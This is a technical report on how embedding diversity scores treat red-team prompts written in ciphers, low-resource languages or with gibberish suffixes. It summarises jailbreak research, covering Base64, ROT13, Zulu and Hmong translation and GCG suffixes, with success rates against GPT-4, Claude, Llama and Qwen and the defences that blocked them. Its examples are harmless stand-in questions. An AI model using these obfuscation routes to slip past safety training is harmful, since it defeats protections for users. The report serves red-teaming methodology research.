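# Ciphers, low-resource languages and gibberish suffixes in embedding-based diversity scores for red-team prompts

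## How embedding diversity scores are computed for red-team prompts

Red-teaming is the testing of an AI system with hostile inputs to find harmful or faulty behaviour before its public release. A red-team prompt is an input, usually text, that a person or a program writes to make a language model misbehave during such a test. The model being tested is called the target model. Traditionally, experts write these prompts by hand. In automated red-teaming, another language model writes them, typically by repeatedly rewriting a set of seed prompts. According to *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), two reasons for automating are that human testing is hard to scale up and that long sessions with harmful material can distress the testers.

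Testers want varied prompts because one successful prompt exposes one weakness, and five hundred rewordings of it expose hardly anything more. A developer who trains the target model to refuse all five hundred may have closed only one gap. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that it also matters who does the testing, since people's backgrounds may influence which strategies they try and which risks they find. Their system therefore rewrites prompts in the voices of invented personas, such as a political strategist and a yoga instructor. The first version of the study ran 200 rounds of 10 rewritings in each of nine experimental conditions, for a total of 18,000 prompts. That is more than anyone will read, so testers need a numerical score to know how varied the prompts are.

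### From a prompt to a vector

The simplest diversity scores count shared words, so they miss paraphrases. "How do I bake bread?" and "What is a good way to make a loaf at home?" have no words in common, although anyone would answer them in much the same way. Sentence encoders, which are models that turn a text into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers), can address this problem. Developers train them to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors.

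Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list (unfamiliar text tends to break into many small pieces). The encoder computes a vector for each token in the light of its neighbours and then, in most designs, averages these into one vector for the whole text. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and popular encoder, that vector has 384 entries. To compare two texts, one takes the cosine similarity of their vectors a and b, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

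cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Length does not affect the result, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, although one is twice as long as the other. An embedding diversity score is any measure of variety that combines these similarities within a set of prompts into one figure.

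### Three scores for a set of prompts

Take three harmless prompts:

1. "How do I bake bread?"
2. "What is a good way to make a loaf at home?"
3. "What time does the last train home leave?"

Suppose an encoder gives a similarity of 0.8 to prompts 1 and 2, 0.1 to prompts 1 and 3, and 0.3 to prompts 2 and 3. (These are made-up figures, chosen for easy arithmetic.)

**Mean pairwise distance** is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs in the set. For n prompts with vectors v₁ to vₙ:

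D = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

The average similarity here is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.4, so D = 0.6. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2023) call average similarity, or its complement, the most widely used similarity-based diversity metric, and show that it grows less sensitive as variety increases. In a large set of m equal groups, with identical items within each group and zero similarity between groups, the average distance is about 1 − 1/m. Two groups give 0.5, four give 0.75 and eight give 0.875. Going from eight kinds of prompt to sixteen adds only about 0.06, which a reader could easily mistake for noise.

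**Distance to the nearest earlier prompt** suits a test in which prompts arrive one at a time, including a search that rewards a program for novelty. Each new prompt gets the distance to whichever earlier prompt it most resembles:

dᵢ = 1 − max cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), over all earlier prompts j < i

In the order above, prompt 2 gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and prompt 3 gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, an average of 0.45. Reordering the same three sentences changes the average. If the train question comes second, it gets 0.9, the loaf question still gets 0.2, and the average rises to 0.55.

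**The Vendi score**, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, takes more machinery. One writes all the similarities into a square table K, with ones on the diagonal, divides it by n, and finds the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. Roughly, each eigenvalue measures how much of the set lies along one independent direction. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to one, so one can treat them like the shares of species in a forest and compute their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly shares are spread. The score is the exponential of that entropy:

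VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For the three prompts, the eigenvalues are about 0.63, 0.31 and 0.06, the entropy is 0.82 and the score is 2.27. The score is usually interpreted as an effective number of distinct items, so this set is about as varied as 2.3 prompts with nothing in common. It ranges from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when every similarity is zero. Doubling the number of unrelated groups doubles the score, whereas mean pairwise distance flattens out.

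The Vendi score also depends on whether features such as topic and language vary together or independently. For example, one set of four prompts might contain two copies of the bread question in English and two copies of the train question in Welsh, while another contains each question once in each language. A pair of prompts has similarity 1 if it shares both topic and language, 0.5 if it shares one and 0 if it shares neither, the same rule that Friedman and Dieng apply to coloured shapes in their illustrations. Mean pairwise distance is 0.67 for both sets, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second. Both sets contain the same two questions, so the extra 0.83 comes entirely from language varying independently of topic. Whether that counts as more variety depends on what the tester is looking for.

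Friedman and Dieng let the user choose the similarity function for the Vendi score. They also advise pairing the score with a separate measure of quality, because it compares the items of a set only with one another. For red-team prompts, choosing a similarity function usually means choosing a sentence encoder, so the score reflects whichever differences between prompts the encoder's embeddings capture.

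### Topic, strategy and surface form

Two red-team prompts can differ in topic, attack strategy or surface form. Topic is what a prompt asks about, such as bread or trains. Attack strategy is how the tester tries to get the target model to comply, for example by asking directly or by putting the request inside a story in which a baker teaches an apprentice. Surface form is the characters used to write the request. Translating "How do you bake bread?" into Welsh as "Sut mae pobi bara?" changes the surface form but keeps the topic and the direct strategy.

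Cosine similarity is a single number, so it can't show why two prompts' embeddings differ. A similarity of 0.3 may mean that the prompts ask about different things, that they ask about the same thing by different methods, or only that the encoder handles their spelling differently.

Taxonomies used in practice also mix surface form with strategy. RainbowPlus, the automated method that Deng and colleagues build on, rewrites prompts using a list of risk categories, which are topics, and a list of attack styles. The attack styles include "misspelling", which changes only the characters. This is partly reasonable, because a tester may misspell a word to get past a filter that would catch the correct spelling, and then the misspelling is itself the strategy. Even so, twenty misspellings of one request all use the same strategy and differ only in surface form.

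### What the scores assume, and where they are in use

Anyone who reports an embedding diversity score assumes that vectors lie far apart because the texts differ in content or method, and that this difference matters for the test.

Deng and colleagues measured diversity with a score based on word overlap and averaged results over six target models. Personas of everyday users, generated during the run, gave the most varied prompts (0.670, against 0.592 for RainbowPlus alone), but the attack success rate rose only from 0.153 to 0.160. The researchers attribute this to details such as age, job and family situation, which bring in new vocabulary and settings without making a prompt more likely to get past a safety filter. A fixed "historical revisionist" persona gave the highest success rate, 0.257, with slightly less variety than the baseline. A higher diversity score therefore doesn't necessarily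 mean that more weaknesses were found, though variety is still useful because developers learn from a failed attack of a new kind that a defence holds.

*PLAGUE* (2025), a framework for automated multi-turn attacks, reports the mean pairwise distance between embeddings and calls it a standard metric. The paper names the encoder as MiniLMv2. The calculation covers only successful attacks and compares those that share a target request from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. This design sensibly holds the topic fixed, but strategy and surface form still vary together. The target model's answers vary too, because each vector represents the whole dialogue and not just the attacker's side. Small encoders also tend to cut off their input after a few hundred tokens, and if this one did, the score mostly compares how the dialogues open.

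The formula in *PLAGUE* is also odd because it divides by the squares of the vector lengths, which gives cosine similarity only when every vector has length one. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), it would return 0.02 instead of 1. This is probably a typo, and it is harmless if the encoder outputs vectors of length one, as many do.

Deng and colleagues mainly measure diversity as one minus Self-BLEU, a measure of how many words the prompts share, and use embeddings as a supplement. For the embedding score, they encode the prompts with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, find the closest unsuccessful prompt to each successful one, and subtract that prompt's vector from the successful one's. The difference should represent the small change that turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. They average the straight-line distances between these difference vectors and call the result Distance Nearest. Despite its name, the score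 does not measure distance to the nearest earlier prompt, and its values are not on the same scale as cosine distances.

Word-overlap and embedding-based scores can disagree about the same prompts. In Deng and colleagues' 2025 experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the target model, the historical revisionist persona lowered the word-overlap score from 0.61 to 0.51, while Distance Nearest rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.96. The reported spread around each Distance Nearest value is about 0.15, so the rise is too small to mean much. A fixed persona repeats the same vocabulary across prompts, which lowers the word-overlap score. Distance Nearest measures how the successful prompts differ from their near misses.

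Both studies chose small encoders from the MiniLM family. The developers of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 trained it mainly on English text. The name MiniLMv2 is less specific, because the 2020 paper that *PLAGUE* cites for it describes a method for compressing large language models into small ones, which has produced both multilingual and English models. *PLAGUE* does not state the encoder's training language, but English is more likely because the dialogues are in English.

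Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, train a model to write multi-turn attacks and claim that the attacks are varied without computing diversity from embeddings. They observe that separate training runs settle on different tactics, and they infer variety from how fast the success rate rises with repeated attempts. Against one target model, Llama-3.1-8B, five attempts per request raised the success rate from 70.6% to 94.8%, compared with 70.0% to 92.6% for a rival method. This is weak evidence for variety because the gap is about two points, and the target models answered with some randomness, so extra attempts would help even an attacker who never changed the prompt.

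Feng and colleagues place an older attack, encoding requests in Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), among the hand-crafted methods that they say lack diversity. In their comparison table, they also do not label GCG, another older attack, as diverse. GCG uses an automated search to find adversarial suffixes, which are strings of usually unreadable tokens appended to a request. They judged the methods without using an encoder, so an embedding score for the same prompts could be quite different.

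Shifting every letter of "How do I bake bread?" by thirteen places in the alphabet gives "Ubj qb V onxr oernq?" A set containing this ciphertext, the English original and a Welsh translation holds one question in three surface forms. Suppose the encoder was trained on little Welsh and almost no shifted text, and gives every pair a similarity of 0.1. Mean pairwise distance is then 0.9 and the Vendi score 2.97, well above the 0.6 and 2.27 of the earlier set, which did contain two topics. A cross-lingual encoder, trained to give a sentence and its translation nearly the same vector, can have the opposite problem. If it gives every pair among three translations a similarity of 0.95, the scores fall to 0.05 and 1.18, even if the target model refuses the request in one language and answers it in another. The similarities in both cases are hypothetical, but they illustrate why, when an encoder fails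 to capture a prompt's meaning or ignores its surface form, it is unclear whether the score reflects the variety of the attacks or the encoder's training.

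## When differently written prompts count as one attack

Before calling a diversity score inflated, one has to define when two prompts count as the same attack. If one question in three surface forms scores 0.9, the score looks inflated to a tester who considers the three prompts one attack, but about right to a tester who treats every language as a separate weakness.

### Four standards of sameness

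Suppose four prompts all succeed against a target model that refuses the same questions in plain English. With harmless questions standing in for harmful ones, the prompts are the bread question in Welsh, the bread question in Base64, the bread question inside the story about the baker and the apprentice, and the train question in Welsh. The number of attacks in this set depends on the standard for counting two prompts as the same attack.

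If prompts that make the same request count as one attack, the four prompts contain two attacks, one about bread and one about trains. Counting by strategy also gives two, but the groups are different, because three prompts ask directly and one uses a story.

A third standard groups prompts by what causes the target model to fail. If the model's refusals don't extend to unfamiliar text, the two Welsh prompts and the Base64 prompt succeed for one reason and the story for another, so there are two attacks. A fourth standard groups prompts by which change to the model, or to the software around it, stops them from working. If training on Welsh refusals stops both Welsh prompts but not the Base64 prompt or the story, there are three attacks.

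Anyone can identify a prompt's request and strategy by reading it. Developers mostly care about why an attack works and what would repair it, which are harder to learn. A tester has to look inside the model to find the cause, and somebody has to try a repair to find out whether it works.

### The case for one attack

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) makes the usual argument for grouping codes and rare languages together. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Developers first train a model on a wide range of text, then give it safety training on a much narrower range. As a result, the model can follow requests in some kinds of text where it never learned to refuse them. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. They distinguish it from competing objectives, where a prompt puts the model's training to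 follow instructions in conflict with its training to refuse, as many role-play prompts do.

Their main example is Base64. Large models probably learn it from general training data, while safety training probably contains few requests written in it. The same list of obfuscations includes ROT13 (which shifts each letter thirteen places), Morse code, Pig Latin and translation into other languages. On this account, the Welsh and Base64 prompts exploit the same gap in safety training.

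Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests on models from early 2023. GPT-4 complied with 3% of them in plain English and with 9% to 34% in Base64, depending on the version of the attack. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 complied with 0% in plain English and 0% to 38% in Base64. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. The companies don't disclose their training data, and the researchers acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. The category also includes requests for unusual output formats and long lists of distracting instructions, so two prompts can share this cause and have little else in common.

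Taxonomies also group these prompts together. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 17 attacks into six categories, according to whether the attack changes the original question and, if so, how it produces the new prompt. The "obfuscation-based" category includes Base64, translation into Zulu, and a method that splits up a request and swaps in harmless-looking synonyms.

GCG, the automated search for adversarial suffixes, is under a different heading, "feedback-based", because it uses signals from the target model to improve the suffix. PAIR, in which one language model rewrites readable prompts according to scores from another, is also "feedback-based". Two other attacks that add a suffix are under separate headings. LAA, which also searches for a suffix but starts from a human-written template, is "heuristic-based", and AdvPrompter, which trains a model to write suffixes,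 is "fine-tuning-based".

The headings have also changed over time. The researchers' project page, *Jailbreak Taxonomy*, lists GCG as "optimization-based". The taxonomy is a reasonable catalogue of how people make attacks, but a shared heading is weak evidence that two prompts exploit the same flaw. An earlier version of the study, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), explains the two obfuscations differently, saying that Base64 hides the question, whereas Zulu works because models have had too little safety training in it.

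### The case for many

The best-known evidence for counting languages separately comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023). Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the answers back and labelled them by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it engaged with the request, as a rejection if it refused, and as unclear if it did neither.

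Yong and colleagues found that 0.96% of the requests succeeded in English, compared with 53.08% in Zulu, 43.08% in Scots Gaelic, 28.85% in Hmong and 15.96% in Guarani. The rate rose to 79.04% when they counted a request as successful if it worked in any of these four low-resource languages. The same calculation gave 21.92% for four languages with a moderate amount of training text and 10.96% for four with plenty.

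The combined figure matters here because it shows how far the failures overlapped. If GPT-4 had failed on the same requests in every language, the combined rate would have equalled the Zulu rate, 53%. If the failures had been independent, like separate coin tosses, it would have been

1 − (0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84) = 0.84

where each number in the brackets is the share of requests that did not succeed in one language. The observed 79% is much nearer to independence. In whole numbers, 411 requests worked in at least one language and 276 worked in Zulu, so 135 worked only in one of the others. A tester who had stopped after Zulu would have missed them.

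The unclear answers weaken this result. In Zulu, GPT-4 refused only 89 requests and gave unclear answers to another 155. All 135 additional successes could have come from those 155, so the other languages may have added only requests that GPT-4 had answered unclearly in Zulu, and none that it had recognised and refused. Without a control that tries four rewordings of each request in Zulu alone, we can't tell how much of the rise came from changing languages and how much from having four tries.

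GPT-4's answers were unclear most often in Hmong (66.53%) and Guarani (65.77%). Often it only identified the language or translated the request into English. In other cases it repeated phrases, described a sensitive word without giving instructions, or misread the request, for example by taking "script" to mean a play. If the unclear answers are excluded, GPT-4 complied with 86% of Hmong requests, 76% of Zulu requests and 47% of Guarani requests, which moves Hmong from third place to first. This ranking isn't necessarily fairer, because the requests that GPT-4 understood in Hmong may have been the simple ones. Yong and colleagues did not investigate whether bad translations or GPT-4's weakness in these languages caused the unclear answers.

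A second reason to count attacks separately is that a fix for one may not stop another. In the same experiment, Base64 succeeded on only one of 520 requests. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have protected GPT-4 against it since the earlier tests. If so, that protection did not stop prompts in Zulu.

Chu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison because they ran the same attacks against eight defences. One was a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable. It cut the average success rate of Zulu prompts from 0.30 to 0.04 and that of GCG's gibberish suffixes from 0.57 to 0.09, but left Base64 at 0.16. Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta built to flag unsafe content, cut Base64 from 0.16 to 0.03 but Zulu only from 0.30 to 0.24. By the perplexity filter's results, Zulu belongs with the GCG suffixes, although the study's own taxonomy groups it with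 Base64.

### Later tests of translated prompts

Later results on translation are mixed, partly because researchers have changed what counts as success. The StrongREJECT scorer (Souly et al., 2024) rates each answer from 0 to 1 and gives a high score only if the answer is both willing and specific, which is stricter than asking whether the model engaged with the request. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used StrongREJECT to score three open models from 2024 on machine translations of a different set of harmful requests.

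For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score rose about fourfold, from 0.026 in English to 0.107 in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the three low-resource languages in the test, but it was still low. For the two Qwen2.5 models, the average in those languages was slightly below the English score (0.077 against 0.088 for the smaller model and 0.081 against 0.095 for the larger). Scores also varied between languages. On the larger Qwen model, Swahili scored 0.131, above English, while Bengali scored 0.032. These results suggest that counting any engaged answer as a success makes translation look more dangerous than it is, since a model may agree to help in Javanese and then say nothing useful. They do not refute the GPT-4 result, which concerned another model and mostly other languages.

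Work published in 2026 still finds that refusal weakens outside English, by amounts that vary a lot:

- *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, reports that refusal of harmful prompts falls from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55%.
- *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) gives average attack success rates in low-resource languages from about 1% to 37% across seven open models.
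- *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relies on human judgements, finds that safeguards in other languages tend to lag only slightly behind English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area.

Some of the spread in refusal rates comes from the tool used to measure them. *AfriGuard* (2026) compares prompts in ten African languages with their English translations and finds low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of the African languages, though the rates for Amharic and Swahili were sometimes higher. The researchers' own refusal detector gave higher rates for the African languages than a standard one, perhaps because it could process longer answers without cutting them off.

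The gap persists in models newer than GPT-4, but the 79% figure can't be assumed to hold for them. The gap has to be measured for each model and language, which is a reason to record languages individually. Even so, not every translation has to count as a new attack. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares refusals in English and Somali, and it describes its test as a check on whether refusal carries over between languages, explicitly not as a new attack.

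### Whether the target model can read the prompt

A coded prompt is an attack only if the target model can decode it. If the model can't, the test doesn't show whether it would refuse the request. A sentence encoder's embedding doesn't show whether the target model can decode the prompt, because it is computed from the prompt's text alone.

Experiments on early models show that the same encoded prompts could be an attack on one model but gibberish to its predecessor. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear answers to 91% of prompts in their main Base64 attack, while GPT-4 gave none. With ROT13, 62% of GPT-4's answers and 91% of Claude v1.3's were unclear.

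Chu and colleagues also measured how often each model answered their 160 forbidden questions with no attack at all, which makes the effect easier to see:

| Target model | Plain question | Base64 | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The plain rates are high because the set includes mild topics, such as political campaigning, that models often answer anyway. Against GPT-3.5, Zulu raised the success rate a great deal, while Base64 did worse than the plain questions. Against Llama 3, both did worse than the plain questions. The researchers suggest that only the more capable models had learned to process encoded text and low-resource languages. The first column is needed to tell whether an encoding helped. Base64 had a 49% success rate against DeepSeek-V3, but the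 plain questions did just as well.

Orgad and colleagues ran into the same limit. None of their three models could decode ROT13, so they reported no results for it, and they dropped Llama-3.1-8B from the Base64 test because it couldn't decode that either. Even the Qwen models were not very vulnerable to Base64. They averaged 0.139 and 0.112 on the 0-to-1 scale, and about a fifth of the answers accounted for most of that. Fifty ROT13 prompts aimed at Llama-3.1-8B might well have had vectors far from those of the English prompts, but none would have counted as an attack because the model couldn't decode them.

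Adversarial suffixes can fail in a similar way. When Orgad and colleagues optimised a suffix against the Qwen models, the suffix displaced the request, and the models responded with unrelated content such as fitness tips or a discussion of Marvel characters. A keyword check for refusals would have counted these responses as successes.

A simple check is to send the target model a harmless question in the same code. If the model can't answer "How do I bake bread?" in ROT13, its response to a harmful request in ROT13 isn't evidence about its safety training. Wei and colleagues included a harmless control of this kind, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure on it in Base64 supported their view that the model was confused rather than cautious. Testers need to repeat the check for each new model. Wei and colleagues expected later models to learn ROT13, so a ROT13 prompt that is useless today may later work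 unchanged.

### What pruning suggests about a shared cause

The main experiment by Orgad and colleagues bears on whether these attacks have a common cause. They searched for the individual weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that a model needs in order to write harmful answers. First they disabled refusal in each model and collected its answers to AdvBench requests. Then they gave every weight w a score:

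I(w) = w × ∂L/∂w, where L = −log p(harmful answer | request)

L is large when the model assigns the harmful answer a low probability. Setting w to zero changes L by roughly −I(w), so if I(w) is strongly negative, removing w would make the answer less likely. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model and largely preserved its performance on general benchmarks.

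They had picked the weights without using any encoded, translated or suffixed prompts. Harmfulness fell on all three anyway:

| Prompts | Target model | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.139 | 0.016 | 88% |
| Base64 | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.112 | 0.027 | 76% |
| Low-resource translation | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.007 | 93% |
| Low-resource translation | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.077 | 0.015 | 81% |
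| Low-resource translation | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.081 | 0.026 | 68% |
| GCG suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.281 | 0.002 | 99% |

The experiment shows that the three attacks depend on some of the same weights at the last step, when the model has begun to comply and produces the harmful answer. This isn't enough to conclude that they are one attack, because the same study finds that these weights are largely separate from those behind refusal. Damaging either set left the other behaviour mostly working. The experiment therefore doesn't explain why the model failed to refuse in the first place, for which mismatched generalization is a proposed explanation.

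Pruning also reduced the harm from attacks that nobody would group with translation, such as supplying the opening words of a compliant answer. If prompts counted as the same attack whenever they depended on these weights, nearly every successful jailbreak would be the same attack and the count would be useless. Pruning is also not yet a shared fix. The pruned models refused some harmless requests, including ordinary questions about financial advice, and the researchers present the work as insight into models rather than a defence ready for use.

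*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which covers only languages, tests whether a model's internal activity still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests when the model fails to refuse. Across 23 languages it mostly did, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of them. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.) In several cases the model rarely refused even though the signal was clear. However, the signal was weaker in low-resource languages, and finding it doesn't prove that the model uses it.

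This is better evidence for a common cause than the pruning result, because it suggests that the same step, from detecting harm to acting on it, fails in many languages. It is still unclear whether Base64 or an optimised suffix disrupts that step too.

### A working standard

From here on, this report counts two prompts as one attack if they make the same request and use the same strategy, whatever language or code they are written in. This is more practical than grouping attacks by cause or repair, because the evidence on causes is incomplete and the repairs tried so far imply conflicting groupings. The tester separately records which surface forms the target model can read, and in which of those it fails.

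By this standard, the four prompts at the start contain three attacks: a direct question about bread, written in two ways; the same question in a story; and a direct question about trains. Some testers prefer to call obfuscation a strategy, as Chu and colleagues do. This does little harm as long as they count it as one strategy, not one per cipher.

The separate axis keeps the useful information from the GPT-4 experiment. An embedding diversity score would treat its 520 requests in four low-resource languages as 2,080 items to compare. Under the standard, they count as 520 attacks, all using the direct strategy and some of them near-duplicates in topic. The results include a success rate for each language and the number of requests that worked in at least one, which was 411. From these, a developer can see that Zulu needs attention and that most of the Hmong results need a better translator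 before anyone draws conclusions from them.

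## What a sentence encoder does with text it was not trained on

A sentence encoder returns a vector for any input, including out-of-distribution text, which is text of a kind that was rare or absent in its training data. Nothing in the output marks the vector for a line of gibberish as unreliable, and a diversity score is computed from it as from any other vector. Depending on the encoder, the vectors for a set of unreadable prompts can be scattered or nearly identical.

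### Fragments, bytes and unknown tokens

The first cause of the difference is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. *Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) examined 40 embedding models whose token lists range from about 30,000 to 250,000 entries. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 30,522 entries and uses a method called WordPiece. For each word, WordPiece finds the longest entry that matches the beginning, then the longest that matches the start of what is left, and so on. The list includes each English letter and digit as its own entry, so WordPiece always splits a nonsense word such as "rvjxme" into short fragments. If a word contains a character that is missing from the list, WordPiece replaces the whole word with the unknown token, a single placeholder used for all such words.

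The WordPiece vocabulary of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has no emoji, so "I like 🍞" and "I like 🚂" both become "i", "like" and the unknown token, between the usual start and end markers. The encoder therefore returns the same vector for both, and their cosine similarity is exactly 1, although one sentence is about bread and the other about trains. Without a space before the emoji, the readable word is lost too, because "bread🍞" becomes a single unknown token.

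Encoders built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, use a byte-level tokenizer. Its 50,265 entries include all 256 bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text, so it never produces the unknown token for ordinary input. The bread emoji is stored as 240, 159, 141, 158 and the locomotive as 240, 159, 154, 130. The tokenizer may merge common runs of bytes into longer tokens, but the two emojis still have different token sequences, so their vectors will normally differ too. How far apart the vectors are depends on what the encoder learned about those bytes, which may be very little.

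SentencePiece, a third common tokenizer, can either replace characters outside its vocabulary with an unknown token or split them into bytes. The version in encoders built on the T5 language model has 32,100 entries and uses an unknown token. The version in encoders built on Mistral-7B uses bytes. A tester therefore has to check the settings of the particular encoder.

These outcomes can be derived from the tokenizers' rules without an experiment. Fifty prompts with the same number of words, all in a script missing from a WordPiece vocabulary, would become the same input. Their mean pairwise distance would be 0 and their Vendi score 1, regardless of their content. Fifty strings of random English letters would become fifty different sequences of fragments and could score as highly varied. Base64 text also tends to break into fragments, but common WordPiece software replaces any unbroken run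 of more than 100 characters with the unknown token.

### Attention, pooling and the length limit

The encoder looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through several layers of attention. Each layer updates a token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the text, and training determines which tokens get large weights. In "How do I bake bread?", the vector for "bake" can take in information from "bread". Fragments of a random string rarely occurred together in training, so the encoder has learned few relations between them. We can't predict the fragments' final vectors from the encoder's design alone.

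Chen and colleagues studied a related case, "sticky tokens". Repeatedly inserting one of these tokens into one of two sentences pulls the similarity between the sentences towards a value typical of the model. In the encoder sentence-t5-base, the Romanian word "lucrarea" pulls it to about 0.8. The researchers found 868 such tokens across the 40 models, including 21 in all-MiniLM-L6-v2. About 22% contained characters outside the standard English alphabet, and these were often fragments cut off from their usual context.

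Chen and colleagues found that sticky tokens in sentence-t5-base often received attention weights above 0.4 in the middle layers, far more than ordinary tokens did. This suggests that a few odd tokens can draw attention away from the rest of a text. The evidence is limited because the researchers inserted each token eight times and examined attention in only one model. Most random strings contain no sticky token.

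Developers call the final averaging step mean pooling. For token vectors h₁ to hₘ, it gives

v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ) / m

Averaging cancels out what is peculiar to single tokens and keeps what they share. Suppose that every token vector is the sum of a part μ, common to all text, and a random part of its own with average squared length σ². Two texts of m tokens with nothing else in common then have a similarity of roughly

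cos ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + σ²/m)

If ‖μ‖² is 1 and σ² is 10, the similarity is 0.5 for texts of 10 tokens and 0.91 for texts of 100. Pooling alone could therefore give long strings of unrelated noise nearly the same vector. If training has removed the common part, however, μ is zero and so is the expected similarity, at any length. This calculation treats tokens as independent, but attention makes the tokens of a text depend on one another.

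By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 truncates input to 256 tokens. That is around 1,000 characters of English, at about four characters per token, or about 500 characters of a random string if it breaks into two-character fragments. Two prompts that begin with the same 256 tokens get the same vector even if the rest differs, and a readable question after 256 tokens of noise has no effect on the score.

### The similarity floor

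In *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user reports a test of gte-large, a widely used encoder. The user compared a sentence about a person telling their name with three other texts. "What is your name?" scored 0.89, "My name is Edward." scored 0.84, and the random string "rvjxme eogh38ahjf eogaljg ads." scored 0.79. Another user reproduced the figures. This is only one example, but 0.79 looks high for a meaningless string.

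The random string probably scored 0.79 because of the similarity floor, the cosine similarity that an encoder assigns even to unrelated texts. Unknown tokens can't be the reason, because the string contains only English letters, digits and a full stop, all of which gte-large's WordPiece vocabulary covers. Chen and colleagues measured something close to the floor by encoding each vocabulary entry separately and averaging the similarity over all pairs. For gte-large, the average was 0.779 with a standard deviation of 0.022. The random string was therefore about half a standard deviation above the average, while the two related sentences were about three and five above it. The comparison is rough because single tokens aren't sentences, but 0.79 appears to be an ordinary score for an unrelated pair.

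The floor varies widely between encoders. The second column of the table below gives the average similarities from Chen and colleagues. The other two columns give the diversity scores that 100 texts would get if every pair had exactly that similarity.

| Encoder | Average similarity of single tokens | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score of 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.188 | 0.81 | 66.0 |
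| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.200 | 0.80 | 63.5 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.525 | 0.47 | 17.3 |
| e5-base | 0.743 | 0.26 | 5.7 |
| gte-large | 0.779 | 0.22 | 4.6 |

A hundred unrelated texts would count as about 64 distinct items with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and as fewer than five with gte-large. Diversity scores from different encoders are therefore not comparable, and a score means little unless the tester names the encoder.

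Random pairs of ordinary texts also have an average similarity above zero. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) encoded about 915,000 Reddit comments. Random pairs had an average similarity of 0.111 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.520 with bge-base-en-v1.5. The average was 0.924 with DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model not trained to compare sentences.

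An encoder with a high floor can still rank pairs well. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six encoders on the same 1,379 sentence pairs, which people had rated for similarity. All six ordered the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. Yet only 17.5% of the pairs reached a similarity of 0.8 with all-mpnet-base-v2, compared with 84.5% with gte-base. A high floor does little harm in search, which uses only the order, but it directly lowers mean pairwise distance, which averages the values themselves.

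Contrastive training is one source of high floors. The encoder receives a text, one related text and many unrelated ones, and training raises the related text's share of the total weight. A text whose similarity to the first is s gets the weight exp(s/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. In another Hugging Face thread, GiliGold's *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a developer of the E5 encoders attributes their typical similarity range of 0.7 to 1.0 to a temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, a related text that scores 0.1 higher than an unrelated one gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times its weight, so further training does little to lower the unrelated text's score. In the same thread, the random string "ajkshdk" scored 0.82 against the word "here", and two unrelated English sentences scored 0.76.

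### Anisotropy

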